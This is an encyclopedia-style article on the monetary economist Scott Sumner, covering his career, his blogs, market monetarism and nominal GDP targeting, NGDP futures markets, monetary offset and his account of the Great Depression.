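# Scott Sumner: career, monetary economics and writing on AI

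## Career at Chicago, Bentley and Mercatus, and the blogs

Scott Sumner (born 1955) is an American monetary economist. He taught at Bentley University in Waltham, Massachusetts, for 33 years and then ran the monetary policy program at the Mercatus Center, a research center at George Mason University in Virginia. He is best known for his blog, The Money Illusion, which he started at 53. There he argued that the Federal Reserve, America's central bank, had caused the Great Recession of 2008–09 by keeping money too tight. He wanted central banks to target total spending in the economy instead of inflation, and a school of thought called market monetarism formed around that proposal. He has also written about AI since 2017.

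### Education and posts

Sumner grew up in Madison, Wisconsin. The University of Chicago accepted him as an undergraduate, but he could not easily afford it and took his BA at the University of Wisconsin. He applied to both again for graduate school and chose Chicago, drawn by Milton Friedman and free-market economics. He told this story to the economist Tyler Cowen in *Scott Sumner on Monetary Rules, Blooming Late, and the Death of Cinema*, an episode of Conversations with Tyler recorded in December 2024. Chicago in the 1970s admitted about 60 doctoral students a year and failed roughly half of them within a few years. The training used little mathematics and many story problems in price theory, and Sumner credits it with the intuition he later relied on as a blogger. Robert Lucas, the leading theorist of rational expectations, chaired his dissertation on currency hoarding, which Sumner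 admits was an odd topic for a Lucas student.

Sumner's career began slowly. In a September 2022 post on The Money Illusion, *Not a workaholic, but persistent*, he recalled a summer job, a semester of unemployment, a semester of teaching at Eau Claire and a year at St. Bonaventure before Bentley hired him in 1982. He arrived with everything finished except his dissertation, which he wrote in a hurry when Bentley was about to let him go. Biographies usually date his PhD to 1985, which is consistent with this account, though he gives no year. A few years later, Bentley denied him tenure because he had published too little. He quickly published several articles, including one in the *Journal of Political Economy*, then reapplied and succeeded. He did nearly all his research after getting tenure, the reverse of the usual academic pattern.

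Sumner left Bentley for Mercatus in 2015. Cowen had encouraged the move, and a donor, Ken Duda, paid for much of the research on monetary reform. Sumner still described himself as director of the program in December 2016, but David Beckworth held that job by the time Sumner retired on September 14, 2022. The Mercatus Center's *Scott Sumner* page now lists him as Ralph G. Hawtrey Chair Emeritus of Monetary Policy (Hawtrey was a British Treasury economist of the interwar years) and professor emeritus at Bentley. FEE's *Scott Sumner* still lists him as directing the program and teaching at Bentley, and the Cato Institute's *Scott Sumner* lists the Hawtrey chair without "emeritus."

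### Research before 2008

In the blog's first year, Bentley University's *A Fresh Voice on Monetary Policy* listed Sumner's specialties as the Great Depression, liquidity traps (what happens to monetary policy when interest rates hit zero) and forward-looking policy, which is based on forecasts rather than past data. In his work on the Depression, he concentrated on the gold standard. He read years of the *New York Times* from the 1920s and 1930s straight through to see how people understood each policy shock before anyone knew its outcome.

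Much of Sumner's later thinking appears in a 1989 paper he wrote with Stephen Silver on an old dispute over whether real wages (pay measured by what it buys) rise or fall in a boom. They concluded that it depends on what drives the boom. As employment rises, real wages fall if stronger demand pushes up prices and pay lags behind, but rise if a better supply of goods pushes prices down. Economists who looked only at price movements, and not at their cause, could therefore find either result. Sumner eventually summarized this as "never reason from a price change," a maxim he applies to exchange rates, inflation and above all interest rates. On his second blog he numbered examples of the mistake, reaching #305 by February 2014 and #341 a year later.

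He also worked on prediction markets, where people trade contracts on a future event and the price serves as a forecast. In articles published in 1995 and 2006, he explored how a central bank might use the price of a futures contract to guide policy. Brendan Greeley of *Businessweek* wrote in a 2012 profile that Sumner had promoted nominal GDP targeting for nearly three decades. Sumner, in *Businessweek on TheMoneyIllusion*, called the profile overly generous. By 2008 he was moving away from these subjects, but the financial crisis drew him back. Sumner, in *Bio*, says that he had just begun research on how cultural values relate to neoliberal reforms, the deregulation, privatization and freer trade of the late twentieth century.

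### The terms of the dispute

Nominal GDP (NGDP) is the value of everything a country produces in a year, measured at that year's prices. Real GDP removes the effect of price changes. Suppose a country produces only bread, with 100 loaves at $1.00 each in the first year and 102 loaves at $1.03 each in the second. Nominal GDP rises about 5 percent, from $100 to $105.06. Real GDP rises 2 percent, because there are two more loaves, and inflation accounts for the other 3 percentage points.

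If prices and a baker's pay both rise 3 percent in a year, she can buy exactly as much bread as before. If she feels richer, she suffers from money illusion, which means thinking in dollars and overlooking what they buy. Money illusion also leads people to resist a cut in dollar pay even when prices are falling just as fast, which is one reason wages adjust slowly when spending drops. Employers then take in less money while their wage bill stays the same, so they lay people off. Debts are also fixed in dollars. Sumner described nominal GDP to Cowen as the income that people, companies and governments use to repay their debts, so when it falls unexpectedly, borrowers default and banks get into trouble.

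Most central banks in rich countries practice inflation targeting, which means they aim for a set rate of inflation, commonly 2 percent a year, and adjust policy when forecast inflation strays from it. The Fed announced such a target only in 2012, but markets had long assumed it had one. Central banks usually adjust policy by changing a short-term interest rate. They cannot cut that rate much below zero, a limit called the zero lower bound, because people would hold cash, which pays nothing, instead of lending at a loss. The Fed cut its rate nearly to zero in December 2008.

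The stance of monetary policy is how tight or easy it is at a given moment. Sumner thinks it is a mistake to judge the stance by the interest rate, as journalists and many economists do when they take a low rate to mean easy money. Most of his disagreement with other economists stems from this.

### The Money Illusion, 2009–2024

Sumner (2024), in *A long strange trip*, wrote that the Fed meeting of September 16, 2008 "radicalized" him, and he dates the change in his life to it. The day after the investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy, the Fed's policy committee left its interest rate at 2 percent. In his memoir, Ben Bernanke, then the Fed's chairman, called this a mistake and partly blamed a lack of time. In October, Sumner saw that markets expected growth and inflation far below anything the Fed could want, and he took this to mean that money was tight. Greg Mankiw and Robert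 Barro, two prominent Harvard economists, gave him more than an hour to make the case. Hardly anyone else seemed to see it that way, and he started a blog on February 2, 2009.

Sumner set out the argument as three premises in The Money Illusion's founding post, *About This Blog*. First, policy is tight or easy only relative to the policy that would achieve the central bank's goals. Second, monetary policy can revive a weak economy even when short-term interest rates are near zero. Third, after the middle of 2008, expected growth in prices and nominal GDP fell further and further below what the Fed was implicitly aiming for. If all three hold, the Fed could have prevented the slump and is to blame for it. Sumner took the second premise word for word from Frederic Mishkin's best-selling textbook, so that any professor who rejected it would be contradicting what he taught his own students.

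The obvious objection was that the Fed had cut interest rates sharply and created a great deal of new money. In answers he added in July 2009, Sumner replied that rates were falling for bad reasons: people who expect a recession borrow less, and expected inflation had collapsed. He also argued that banks and the public want to hold far more cash when prices are falling and interest rates are near zero. In addition, the Fed had begun paying banks interest on their reserves in October 2008, which encouraged them to hold on to the new money.

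Sumner also reversed the usual account of the crisis, arguing that falling spending, and the expectation of further falls, was doing much of the damage to the banks. He pointed out that nominal GDP had kept growing at more than 3 percent for almost a year after the financial trouble began and plunged only later, in a passage quoted in *The Money Illusion* (2009), a post on Andrew Sullivan's blog The Dish. The timing is suggestive but not conclusive, since a banking crisis might also take a year to reduce consumer spending.

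Sullivan's notice appeared on February 26. In March Cowen told readers of his blog, Marginal Revolution, that the world should be beating a path to Sumner's door. Sumner also published The Money Illusion's *An open letter to Mr. Krugman* that month, addressed to Paul Krugman, the *New York Times* columnist and an expert on liquidity traps. Krugman answered on March 2. In a passage that Cowen reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Paul Krugman responds to Scott Sumner* (2009), he wrote that new money has no effect at zero interest because the Fed merely swaps one asset that pays nothing for another. He wrote that a believable promise of inflation above 2 percent would work, but he did not think the Fed could realistically make one, so he favored government spending and the rescue of the banks. Cowen thought this reply did not address the several methods Sumner had proposed.

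Sumner and Krugman disagreed less than their tone suggested. Sumner agreed that temporary injections of money do little, but said, citing Krugman, that permanent ones work even in a liquidity trap. They disagreed about whether a cautious central bank could be persuaded to promise a permanent injection. Krugman's pessimism was reasonable, since the Fed made no such promise in 2009, but Sumner complained that economists should have been demanding one anyway. In a later post on The Money Illusion, *Vindication is sweet, recovery would be even sweeter*, he called the exchange his first claim to fame, at least among his colleagues.

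On the economics blogs of those years, posts drew replies from other bloggers within the week, and readers joined in. James Hamilton, an economist at the University of California, San Diego, worried that with the financial system paralyzed, extra spending would raise prices but not output. In a post kept in The Money Illusion's *Archive for February 2009* (2009), Sumner conceded that there was some truth in this and noted that he and Hamilton recommended similar policies. In September, Jeffrey Rogers Hummel, who had never heard of Sumner before the blog, wrote in Cato Unbound's *Explanation vs. Prescription* (2009) that the blog had caught the attention of prominent macroeconomists of nearly every persuasion.

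When Sumner reached his 2,001st post in May 2013, he counted over 3,000 single-spaced pages. In The Money Illusion's *2001* he printed an appraisal by a student, Garrett MacDonald, who had read all of it over a winter break and thought that defending the same views against so many attacks had sharpened them. Sumner disagreed, saying he found his early posts more thoughtful, and invited criticism. One reader praised him for answering every comment, if only with a word, but added that he had grown testier over the years. Another made the same complaint more harshly. In his farewell post, Sumner regretted having been too harsh on people he disagreed with, including Bernanke.

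Sumner's public influence peaked in September 2012, when the Fed announced a large new program of bond purchases and several journalists gave him some of the credit. The Dish's *The Power Of Blogging* (2012) quoted Matthew Yglesias, who marveled that a Bentley professor without a famous book had shifted the public debate. Kevin Drum, in Mother Jones' *The Man Behind Ben Bernanke's Policy Announcement Yesterday Was Probably….Ben Bernanke* (2012), doubted that Bernanke had needed Sumner's prompting. That November, *Foreign Policy* ranked Sumner 15th on its list of the top 100 global thinkers, a place he shared with Bernanke, whose policies he had attacked for nearly four years.

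### EconLog and The Pursuit of Happiness

In January 2014 Sumner began writing for a second blog while continuing his first. This was EconLog, the group blog of Econlib, an economics site run by the foundation Liberty Fund. He began as a guest, and a year later Econlib's editor, Lauren Landsburg (2015), announced that he would stay as a regular alongside Bryan Caplan and David Henderson. When Sumner rewrote The Money Illusion's introduction, *About this blog* (2009), in December 2016, he said that most of his monetary posts now went to EconLog, along with his more "respectable" ones, and that anyone with time for only one of his blogs should read EconLog.

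He also wrote that he had met his original objectives, since economists now widely understood the importance of stable NGDP growth, though he did not know whether he had contributed to this. That freed him to write about other subjects. He listed neoliberalism, pragmatism and utilitarianism (the view that the best policy is the one that produces the most happiness), which he favored, and nationalism, which he opposed. During the Trump years he wrote more and more about nationalism.

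Econlib's *Scott Sumner* indexes his EconLog posts, which regularly cover interest rates and the Fed but also zoning, Chinese provinces, drug laws, immigration and whether art progresses as science does. They include six posts about AI published between August 2023 and December 2024. On The Money Illusion he reviewed films every quarter, and Cowen has called Sumner perhaps his favorite movie critic. *My favourite Scott Sumner blog posts*, a reader's compilation, includes essays on death, modernism and how moral norms change.

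Sumner closed The Money Illusion on September 1, 2024. He thought the blog had deteriorated, partly because of burnout and partly because the world had become bleaker, with socialism making a modest comeback and nationalism a large one. Its successor is the Substack newsletter The Pursuit of Happiness. He introduced it to EconLog's readers the next day, in a post now in Liberty Fund's archive, by asking which real policies they opposed despite believing they would make the world happier. Sidestack's directory entry *The Pursuit of Happiness* lists the newsletter's motto, "Nostalgia for the Neoliberal Era," and a price of $5 a month for the full archive.

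He told Cowen that December that he would write no more books and that the new blog was half job, half hobby. His last EconLog post, listed in Econlib's *EconLog Archive*, appeared on August 25, 2025. Henderson resigned from the site the same day to concentrate on his own Substack.

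## Market monetarism and nominal GDP targeting

Lars Christensen, a Danish economist and blogger, coined the name "market monetarism" in 2011 for the views that Sumner and a few like-minded bloggers had developed. Like Milton Friedman, the founder of modern monetarism, they hold the central bank responsible for booms and slumps in total spending. Friedman wanted the bank to keep the quantity of money growing at a steady rate. Market monetarists think that rule fails because velocity, the number of times a dollar changes hands in a year, is too unstable. They want the bank to stabilize spending directly, using markets as a guide.

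### Money, wages and debts

Market monetarism starts from Sumner's view that low interest rates do not show that money is easy. A long period of tight money lowers expected inflation and growth, which leads to low rates. Friedman made this point about Japan in 1998, and Sumner repeats it in *A Market-Driven Nominal GDP Targeting Regime* (2013).

Sumner prefers to judge policy by expected growth in nominal GDP. In an article for the Australian magazine *Policy*, Sumner (2013) argued that American money since mid-2008 had been the tightest in 50 years as measured by inflation, a measure he took from Bernanke, and the tightest since the early 1930s as measured by nominal GDP growth. If money is tight whenever spending is expected to fall short, then every collapse in spending counts as tight money, whatever the central bank did. The claim that tight money caused a recession is therefore informative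 only if the bank could have done something about it, so the argument depends heavily on what central banks can do at zero interest rates.

*The Case for Nominal GDP Targeting* (Sumner, 2012) explains why a fall in nominal GDP leads to job losses. Suppose firms take in $1,000 a day and pay seven workers $100 each, which leaves $300 in profit. If spending drops to $900 and daily pay stays at $100, either profits fall by a third or someone loses a job. In practice both happen. Roger Farmer, an economist who came late to these arguments, calls this Sumner's "musical chairs" model in *Scott Sumner and Musical Chairs* (Farmer, 2015). Sumner thinks the ideal policy would stabilize the growth of hourly wages, but wages are hard to measure and he doubts that politicians would accept a wage target, so he favors nominal GDP as the next best target.

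If people stopped spending, a central bank would respond the same way under an inflation target as under an NGDP target. The responses differ when supply changes. Sumner imagines an embargo that cuts oil imports by 10 percent and raises the price of oil by 60 percent. A central bank that holds the overall price index to its target has to push other prices down, and since wages are slow to follow, unemployment rises. Under an NGDP target, the bank would let inflation rise for a while as output fell.

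He makes a similar argument about debt. Suppose lenders charge 5 percent because they expect 2 percent inflation and 3 percent real growth. Then a supply shock brings 5 percent inflation and no growth. Lenders earn nothing in real terms, but no one else gains either, and borrowers still have the dollar incomes they had planned to repay from. If the central bank had held inflation at 2 percent, those incomes would have grown more slowly and more borrowers would have defaulted.

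Sumner came to find the practical arguments stronger than these. In official figures, American housing costs rose about 8 percent over the six years to 2012, while the Case-Shiller index of house prices fell nearly 35 percent. Housing made up 39 percent of the core price index, so the choice of housing measure greatly affected measured inflation. The Fed also had a public relations problem when it tried to raise inflation in 2010, because people thought it wanted to increase their cost of living. Sumner thought it should have said it wanted to raise their incomes.

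### Level targeting

Suppose a central bank wants nominal GDP to grow 4 percent a year from a starting point of 100. The target is then 104 in the first year and 108.16 in the second. If a slump reduces nominal GDP to 98 in the first year, a bank that targets the level must still aim for 108.16 in the second, which requires growth of about 10.4 percent. A bank that targets only the growth rate aims for 4 percent growth from 98. That leaves nominal GDP at 101.92, almost 6 percent below the path on which people had based their wages and mortgages, and the rule does not require the bank to close the gap.

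The promise to catch up should also make the slump smaller. A firm that expects its customers' spending to be back on the path in a year has less reason to cancel an investment now. Sumner once thought that the Fed's main failures were its reliance on past data and interest rates. By 2012 he had decided that the lack of a level target was worse than either, partly because of Japan. The Bank of Japan could miss its goal by a little every year and call each miss minor, yet one broad measure of Japanese prices had fallen more than 15 percent since the mid-1990s. If it had aimed at a fixed price level of 100, repeated misses of 1 percent would have left prices steady at 99.

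John Taylor, the Stanford economist who devised the best-known formula for setting interest rates, criticized NGDP targets in 1985. He later granted on the Hoover Institution's site that targeting the level of NGDP removes some of the instability he had found, because growth should run above its long-run rate after a slump, but he still saw many of the same problems.

*Another Round With Scott Sumner*, in The American Conservative, raises a different objection: a 5 percent path is really 2 percent inflation plus a guess that the economy can grow 3 percent, so someone still has to estimate its potential. That is true, but a wrong guess does little harm. If the economy can grow only 2 percent, a 5 percent path yields 3 percent inflation. People can get used to that, whereas an unexpected fall in spending hits them after their wages and debts are fixed. It is harder to decide how fast to return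 to the path after a large miss, because nominal growth of 10.4 percent in a single year would be difficult to engineer without a burst of inflation.

### Policy at zero interest rates

Sumner argues that a central bank whose interest rate has reached zero can still buy longer-term bonds, push down the exchange rate or promise easier policy in the future. Since it can create money without limit, a determined central bank can always reduce the value of its currency. *Why the Fiscal Multiplier Is Roughly Zero* (Sumner 2013) points to Japan, which had just pushed the yen down sharply with rates near zero.

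Sumner concedes that a central bank might run out of things to buy. If it had bought the whole national debt and spending was still too low, he sees three options: buy riskier assets, adopt a steeper NGDP path so that people want to hold less cash, or accept a shortfall. He thought the United States was far from that point in 2013. This answers the charge that the Fed was powerless, but not Krugman's 2009 doubt about whether anyone would believe a cautious central bank's promises. Sumner's remedy, a level target, works only if the public expects the bank to keep to it when inflation rises.

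### Letting a futures market set policy

A central bank that targets NGDP needs a forecast of it. Sumner would take that forecast from a market, because traders combine more kinds of information than a committee does and lose money when they are wrong. One example he likes to cite, chosen with hindsight, is the Fed meeting of September 16, 2008, when the committee worried about inflation. Bond prices that day implied inflation of 1.23 percent a year over the next five years, and the actual rate up to mid-2013 was about 1.4 percent.

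In the full version of his plan, the Fed stops setting interest rates. Sumner works through it with a growth target of 3.65 percent:

1. The Fed offers to buy or sell any number of NGDP futures at $1.0365. A year later each contract pays next year's NGDP divided by this year's.
2. A trader who expects growth above 3.65 percent buys. If growth turns out to be 5 percent, the contract pays $1.05 and the trader makes 1.35 cents. A trader who expects less sells, and makes 1.65 cents if growth is only 2 percent. Each puts down about 10 cents as security.
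3. For every dollar of contracts that traders buy, the Fed sells perhaps $1,000 of bonds, which takes money out of the economy. For every dollar that they sell, it buys $1,000 of bonds and puts money in.
4. Trading goes on until the quantity of money is such that the market as a whole expects 3.65 percent.

To make his plan seem less strange, Sumner explains it as a series of changes to the Fed's existing committee. The Fed would first tie each member's pay to the accuracy of their forecasts. It would then let anyone join and weight votes by the money behind them. When he presented a similar plan at the New York Fed, the audience thought the Fed could do the job just as well as the market.

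He also describes milder versions. The Fed could run auctions at several possible interest rates and adopt the one at which buyers and sellers of the futures balance. Under a proposal by Bill Woolsey, another market monetarist, the Fed would keep its discretion but stand ready to trade the contracts at the target price. It would then face enormous losses if it let expected spending collapse. Sumner expects the Fed to adopt Woolsey's version first, after a trial in which it only monitors the market's forecasts.

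Ben Bernanke and Michael Woodford, a leading monetary theorist, published the best-known criticism in 1997, arguing that if the Fed reacts to the futures price and traders know that it will, the price never leaves the target and gives the Fed no signal. Sumner's design avoids this problem because it deliberately fixes the price and draws its information from how much people buy and sell. Bernanke and Woodford accepted that a market could be used to predict the right policy setting.

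A more practical worry is that nobody would trade. Sumner compares the market to a guardrail on a mountain road, which is useful even if no car ever touches it. If traders expected NGDP to be 2 percent below target, a seller could earn 20 percent on the security deposit, which should attract someone. The Fed could also subsidize trading. In *Robin Hanson on prediction markets*, a post on The Money Illusion, he adds that markets with only thousands of dollars at stake can forecast well.

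His answer on manipulation is weaker. He cites experiments in which attempts to rig a prediction market failed because other traders profited by betting against them. But in his example each dollar of contracts moves $1,000 of bonds, so someone with $100,000 for security deposits could buy $1 million of contracts and trigger a $1 billion bond sale. Other traders could reverse the sale at the same cost, and the Fed could, as he suggests, bet against suspicious trades. Still, nobody has run such an experiment with a market that controls a nation's money supply.

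Sumner's first attempt at an NGDP prediction market, in 2015, offered about $5,000 in prizes for the annual forecast, according to his Econlib post (2017) announcing a larger one. For the larger market, the Mercatus Center and Hypermind, a prediction-market company, opened contracts on NGDP growth from the first quarter of 2017 to the first quarter of 2018, and on the year after that. Traders used play money and competed for $70,000 in Amazon gift certificates. Each contract paid ten times the growth rate, so a price of $40 meant a forecast of 4 percent.

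Sumner's *How Prediction Markets Can Improve Monetary Policy* (2018) reports that the first contract opened at 3.3 percent, soon rose to about 4 percent and reached nearly 4.8 percent by January 2018. The official figure, announced in April, was 4.8 percent. The January price is limited evidence that the market could forecast well, because most of the year in question was over by then and some of the traders told Mercatus that they relied on the Fed's own running estimates of GDP. A central bank would have needed the early price, which at about 4 percent was too low by about 0.8 points. Sumner did not compare the market's record with that of professional forecasters, and he called the project a demonstration. Mercatus ran further contests for 2020 to 2022.

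### Monetary offset

In the textbook account, a government that spends an extra dollar raises total spending by more than a dollar, because whoever receives it spends part of it. The fiscal multiplier is the ratio of the total increase to the government's original spending. Sumner thinks the multiplier is roughly zero when the central bank is doing its job.

Suppose the central bank wants nominal GDP to reach 104 and expects its current policy to achieve that. Congress then passes a stimulus that would raise spending to 106. The bank now expects to overshoot, so it tightens until the forecast is 104 again. The stimulus has changed who spends the money and increased the national debt, but total spending is the same. The argument works in reverse for budget cuts, and an inflation target leads to much the same result. Sumner compares the government to a child tugging at the steering wheel while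 a parent holds the car on the road. Tax cuts that make people produce more are an exception, since they raise output without raising prices and give the bank no reason to tighten.

Christensen found the same logic in a note from New Zealand's central bank. *In New Zealand the Sumner Critique is official policy* (The Market Monetarist, 2012) quotes the note's equation, in which the monetary setting equals the bank's target for demand minus whatever the government adds. American officials were less explicit, but in December 2012 the Fed adopted the Evans Rule, named after Charles Evans, president of the Chicago Fed. It promised to keep rates near zero until unemployment fell to 6.5 percent or inflation rose above 2.5 percent, so a stimulus that reduced unemployment faster would have led the Fed to raise rates earlier.

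The following year seemed to test monetary offset. Taxes rose and spending cuts followed, and estimates that Sumner recalled on Econlib (2015) implied a loss of 1.5 to 2 percent of GDP. Employers instead added over 200,000 jobs a month in the first half of 2013, slightly more than the year before. Sumner and his Mercatus colleague David Beckworth took this as good evidence for offset. The economics blogger Noah Smith was unconvinced. On Noahpinion (2014), he cited Brad DeLong's point that 2013 was a real experiment only if policy had departed from what people already expected, which is hard to establish. No one knows how fast the economy would have grown without the cuts, either.

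Sumner accepts that monetary offset can fail. He wrote in Econlib's *Monetary offset is more mainstream than you think* that central banks on a gold standard may be unable to do it and that incompetent ones may fail to. In The Money Illusion's *Rogoff on monetary stimulus*, he called a fiscal multiplier of zero a baseline, or an average over long periods. He thinks the best argument against him is that the Fed is uneasy about buying bonds on a huge scale and so might not fully offset budget cuts once rates hit zero. This is a large concession, because governments most often turn to stimulus under those conditions.

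### The Reserve Bank of New Zealand replies

New Zealand pioneered inflation targeting in 1990. When the Adam Smith Institute, a London think tank, published Sumner's case for replacing it, a news agency asked the Reserve Bank of New Zealand for comment. In the story, which ran in NBR (2011) on April 13, the bank replied that inflation targeting had worked and that nearly every country to adopt it had kept it. The NZ Herald reported that the bank also called an NGDP target complex and technical, and said that large revisions to GDP would make policy hard to explain. The bank's agreement with the government already let it take output into account and ignore one-off effects such as a sales tax increase.

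The complaint about revisions has some merit. In The Money Illusion's *Archive for July 2011* (2011), Sumner noted that official estimates of the fall in American NGDP between mid-2008 and mid-2009 had grown from about 2 percent to 3 percent and then to nearly 4 percent. He was pleased, because a deeper fall strengthened his case about the recession. But a central bank relying on the first estimate would have seen only about half of the fall. His answer is to guide policy by market forecasts and to settle contracts on the third official estimate, which comes out about three months after the quarter ends. If statisticians later redefine GDP, the bank should move its target path by the same amount.

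As for complexity, he thinks the public understands income better than inflation. According to the New Zealand blog Offsetting Behaviour (2011), Sumner had supplied a better objection himself by saying that NGDP targeting works best in large, diversified economies. New Zealand's GDP depends heavily on the world price of milk. Even so, *Inflation Targeting and Economic Reforms in New Zealand* (2015), a modeling study, found that nominal income targeting would have served the country better than inflation targeting before its market reforms.

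### Forerunners

NGDP targeting predates Sumner. Friedrich Hayek sometimes argued for stable nominal income in the 1930s, and the British economist James Meade proposed targeting it in 1978. According to Sumner's *Basil Halperin on eclectically optimal policy* (2026), the American monetary economist Bennett McCallum took up the idea around 1980. McCallum worked with mainstream models but insisted that the quantity of money matters. Because economists cannot agree on which model is right, he looked for a rule that would do reasonably well in many of them. Sumner uses the same reasoning in his case for NGDP targeting. George Selgin had long argued that prices should fall when productivity rises. In Cato Unbound's *Between Fulsomeness and Pettifoggery* (2009), he wrote that he agreed with Sumner so much that he found it hard to comment.

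Proposals to use markets to guide policy also have a history. In 1982, Earl Thompson of UCLA proposed a target based on a wage index. Sumner published his plan for NGDP futures in 1989, and that design is his most distinctive technical contribution. Monetary offset is an older idea, and Sumner says economists understood it well by the 1990s. His contribution after 2008 was to combine these ideas into an explanation of the recession and to keep arguing for it in public until other economists had to respond.

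### Influence on the Fed

According to Vox, several well-known economists endorsed NGDP targeting in 2011, including Krugman and Christina Romer, formerly President Obama's chief economist. That November, the Fed's policy committee discussed the idea and rejected it. In May 2012, Evans became the first sitting member of the committee to support it. On September 13, the Fed announced that it would buy $40 billion of mortgage bonds a month until the job market improved substantially, and *The Atlantic* hailed Sumner as "the blogger who saved the economy."

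Sumner gave a more modest account, crediting Woodford with influencing the September decision and describing it as "baby steps" toward what he wanted. The Fed had dropped the fixed end date of its earlier programs and promised to keep money easy well into the recovery, which hinted at making up for past shortfalls, but it did not raise its inflation goal or adopt an NGDP target. Sumner believes that the Fed follows the consensus of academic economists, so the way to change policy is to change their minds, a view he repeated to Open Philanthropy (2015). If so, his blog could have mattered by making a neglected idea respectable. The timing is consistent with this, but Woodford and Evans had more direct access to the people who voted.

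### The 2020 framework and the inflation that followed

In August 2020 the Fed announced that it would aim for inflation averaging 2 percent over time, and would let it run above 2 percent for a while after a period below. This was the closest the Fed had come to level targeting. Sumner welcomed the change in *The Hill* that September, under the headline "New Fed approach takes inflation targeting more seriously." In April 2021 he wrote there that it was not yet time to worry about inflation.

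Consumer price inflation peaked at 9.1 percent in June 2022. By then Sumner had turned sharply against the Fed, and in March he titled a post "100% of excessive inflation is due to bad monetary policy." He reasoned that broken supply chains and expensive oil could explain why a given amount of spending bought fewer goods, but not why nominal GDP grew about 12 percent during 2021. He also complained that the Fed had applied its averaging in only one direction, making up for low inflation but not for high. Many economists give more weight to supply, and the "100%" depends on holding the central bank responsible for everything that spending does. But a true level target would have required tightening in 2021, just as it would have required stimulus in 2009, which counters the criticism that NGDP targeting is a recipe for permanently easy money.

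In August 2025 the Fed dropped its promise to make up for past inflation shortfalls and went back to ordinary inflation targeting. No major central bank targets nominal GDP, but the idea has more support among researchers. Basil Halperin, a young macroeconomist whom Sumner compares to McCallum, has built a model with Daniele Caratelli. In it, a firm that becomes more productive cuts its price while other firms leave theirs unchanged. The best policy in the model lets the average price level fall as output rises, which in the simplest case keeps nominal GDP constant.

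By late 2026 market monetarists again thought money was too easy. Christensen (2026), in *The Greenspan rule is still telling the Fed to hike*, reported that consumer spending in dollars had risen 6.2 percent in a year, against the 4.5 percent that he considers consistent with 2 percent inflation. He wanted the Fed to raise its interest rate, then 3.75 to 4 percent, by half a point, twice what traders expected. He acknowledged, however, that financial markets were already pricing in a slowdown. There is still no liquid NGDP futures market against which he could check that forecast.

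## The books on the Great Depression and the Great Recession

Sumner's explanation of 2008 grew out of two decades of work on the 1930s. He wrote most of his first book, *The Midas Paradox*, long before he started blogging, though the Independent Institute, a California think tank, published it only in December 2015. In it, he tries to explain why American industrial output rose and fell more than a dozen times during the Depression. He blames gold hoarding, which drove down prices, and New Deal policies that pushed up wages from 1933. *The Money Illusion*, which the University of Chicago Press published in 2021, applies much of the same thinking to the Great Recession.

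### How hoarding gold lowered prices

Until 1933 the dollar was fixed to gold at $20.67 an ounce. Gold could therefore become more valuable only if other prices fell, so any central bank or household that hoarded it helped push prices down. The book's title refers to the way people made themselves poorer when they all tried to hold more of the world's limited gold at once.

Joshua Hendrickson (2017), reviewing *The Midas Paradox* in the *Journal of Economic History*, explains that Sumner divides the demand for gold into two parts: the amount of currency people want to hold, and the gold reserve ratio, the amount of gold central banks keep behind each dollar of currency. If central banks own $10 billion of gold and keep 40 cents of it behind every dollar, they can issue $25 billion. If they keep 50 cents instead, they can issue only $20 billion, and prices have to fall 20 percent for that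 to buy as much as $25 billion did. Prices also fall if the public wants to hold more currency. A government can reverse the fall by raising the dollar price of gold, since the same gold will then back more dollars.

By Sumner's measure, the world's gold reserve ratio was stable from June 1928 to October 1929 and then rose sharply for a year. France and the United States were taking in gold without issuing currency to match. The public then began hoarding currency. According to figures that Arnold Kling quoted in a review for Econlib, people increased their currency holdings by about 5 percent between October 1930 and the end of 1932 while world prices fell 25 percent, so the cash they held could buy about 40 percent more. Germany's financial crisis and Britain's devaluation in 1931 set off further rushes into gold.

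Because wages fell more slowly than prices, workers became more expensive to employ and firms cut jobs. Sumner wrote that if he could show only one slide in a talk on the Depression, he would show his chart of industrial production and real wages from 1929 to 1939. In the chart, production fell when real wages rose and recovered when real wages fell.

### Devaluation and wage codes in 1933

In April 1933 President Roosevelt began pushing down the dollar's value, hoping to return prices to their 1926 level. By late 1934 gold cost $35 an ounce. Industrial production rose 57 percent between March and July 1933, and wholesale prices rose 22 percent in the twelve months after March. The Fed had not expanded the money supply beforehand. Sumner argues that investors expected more money in the future and immediately bid up shares and commodities, which made production profitable again.

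The recovery stopped in July 1933, and the stock market crashed that month. Under the National Industrial Recovery Act, the administration pressed employers to shorten hours and raise hourly pay, and the average wage rose 22.3 percent in two months. Industrial production in July 1935 was about the same as two years earlier, and growth resumed only after the Supreme Court struck down the act. Sumner counts five such wage shocks under Roosevelt and thinks wage policy lengthened the Depression by six or seven years.

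H. Clark Johnson, who had written an earlier book on French gold hoarding, thought this went too far. He would not call the years from July 1933 to July 1937 a second depression, because production rose about 40 percent and passed its 1929 peak. Sumner replied on EconLog that without the high-wage policy, output might have recovered as fast as it did in 1921–22, which would have ended the Depression in a couple of years. No one can test that claim, but a 22 percent jump in wages is an obvious explanation for two years of stagnation right after a record surge. Firms that saw the wage codes coming also had a reason to produce early, which would exaggerate both the boom and the stagnation that followed.

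### Reading causes from market reactions

To establish what moved the economy, Sumner matched daily changes in stock, commodity and gold prices with that day's news. His method relies on the efficient markets hypothesis, which holds that prices absorb new information almost at once. Milton Friedman had relied on slower evidence, showing that turning points in the money supply came before turning points in income. Critics answered that coming first does not make something a cause. *Epistemic artifacts and the modal dimension of modeling* recounts this dispute. If a price jumps within hours of an announcement, there are fewer other explanations to rule out.

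The method is most convincing for the months after April 1933, when gold traded at a free-market price that changed daily with the outlook for the dollar, so Sumner could see how other markets responded. It is much less convincing for the crash of October 1929. The economist Robert Murphy (2016), in the *Quarterly Journal of Austrian Economics*, pointed out that Sumner set out to explain why sensible investors would have been highly optimistic in September and "much more pessimistic" in November, but about twenty pages later needed them to be only "somewhat pessimistic." Yet stocks fell almost 13 percent on October 28 and another 12 percent the next day. Sumner concedes that a clear link between monetary policy and the crash is almost impossible to establish.

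Sumner can answer that his explanation of the Depression does not depend on the 1929 stock market crash, since a similar crash in 1987 did no visible harm to the economy. But Murphy also found a problem in the gold figures. The gold reserve ratio rose no more over the year to January 1930 than over the year to April 1929, yet production was growing in April and collapsing in January. Sumner's account of the Depression's first months therefore works only if investors foresaw a tightening that had mostly not yet happened.

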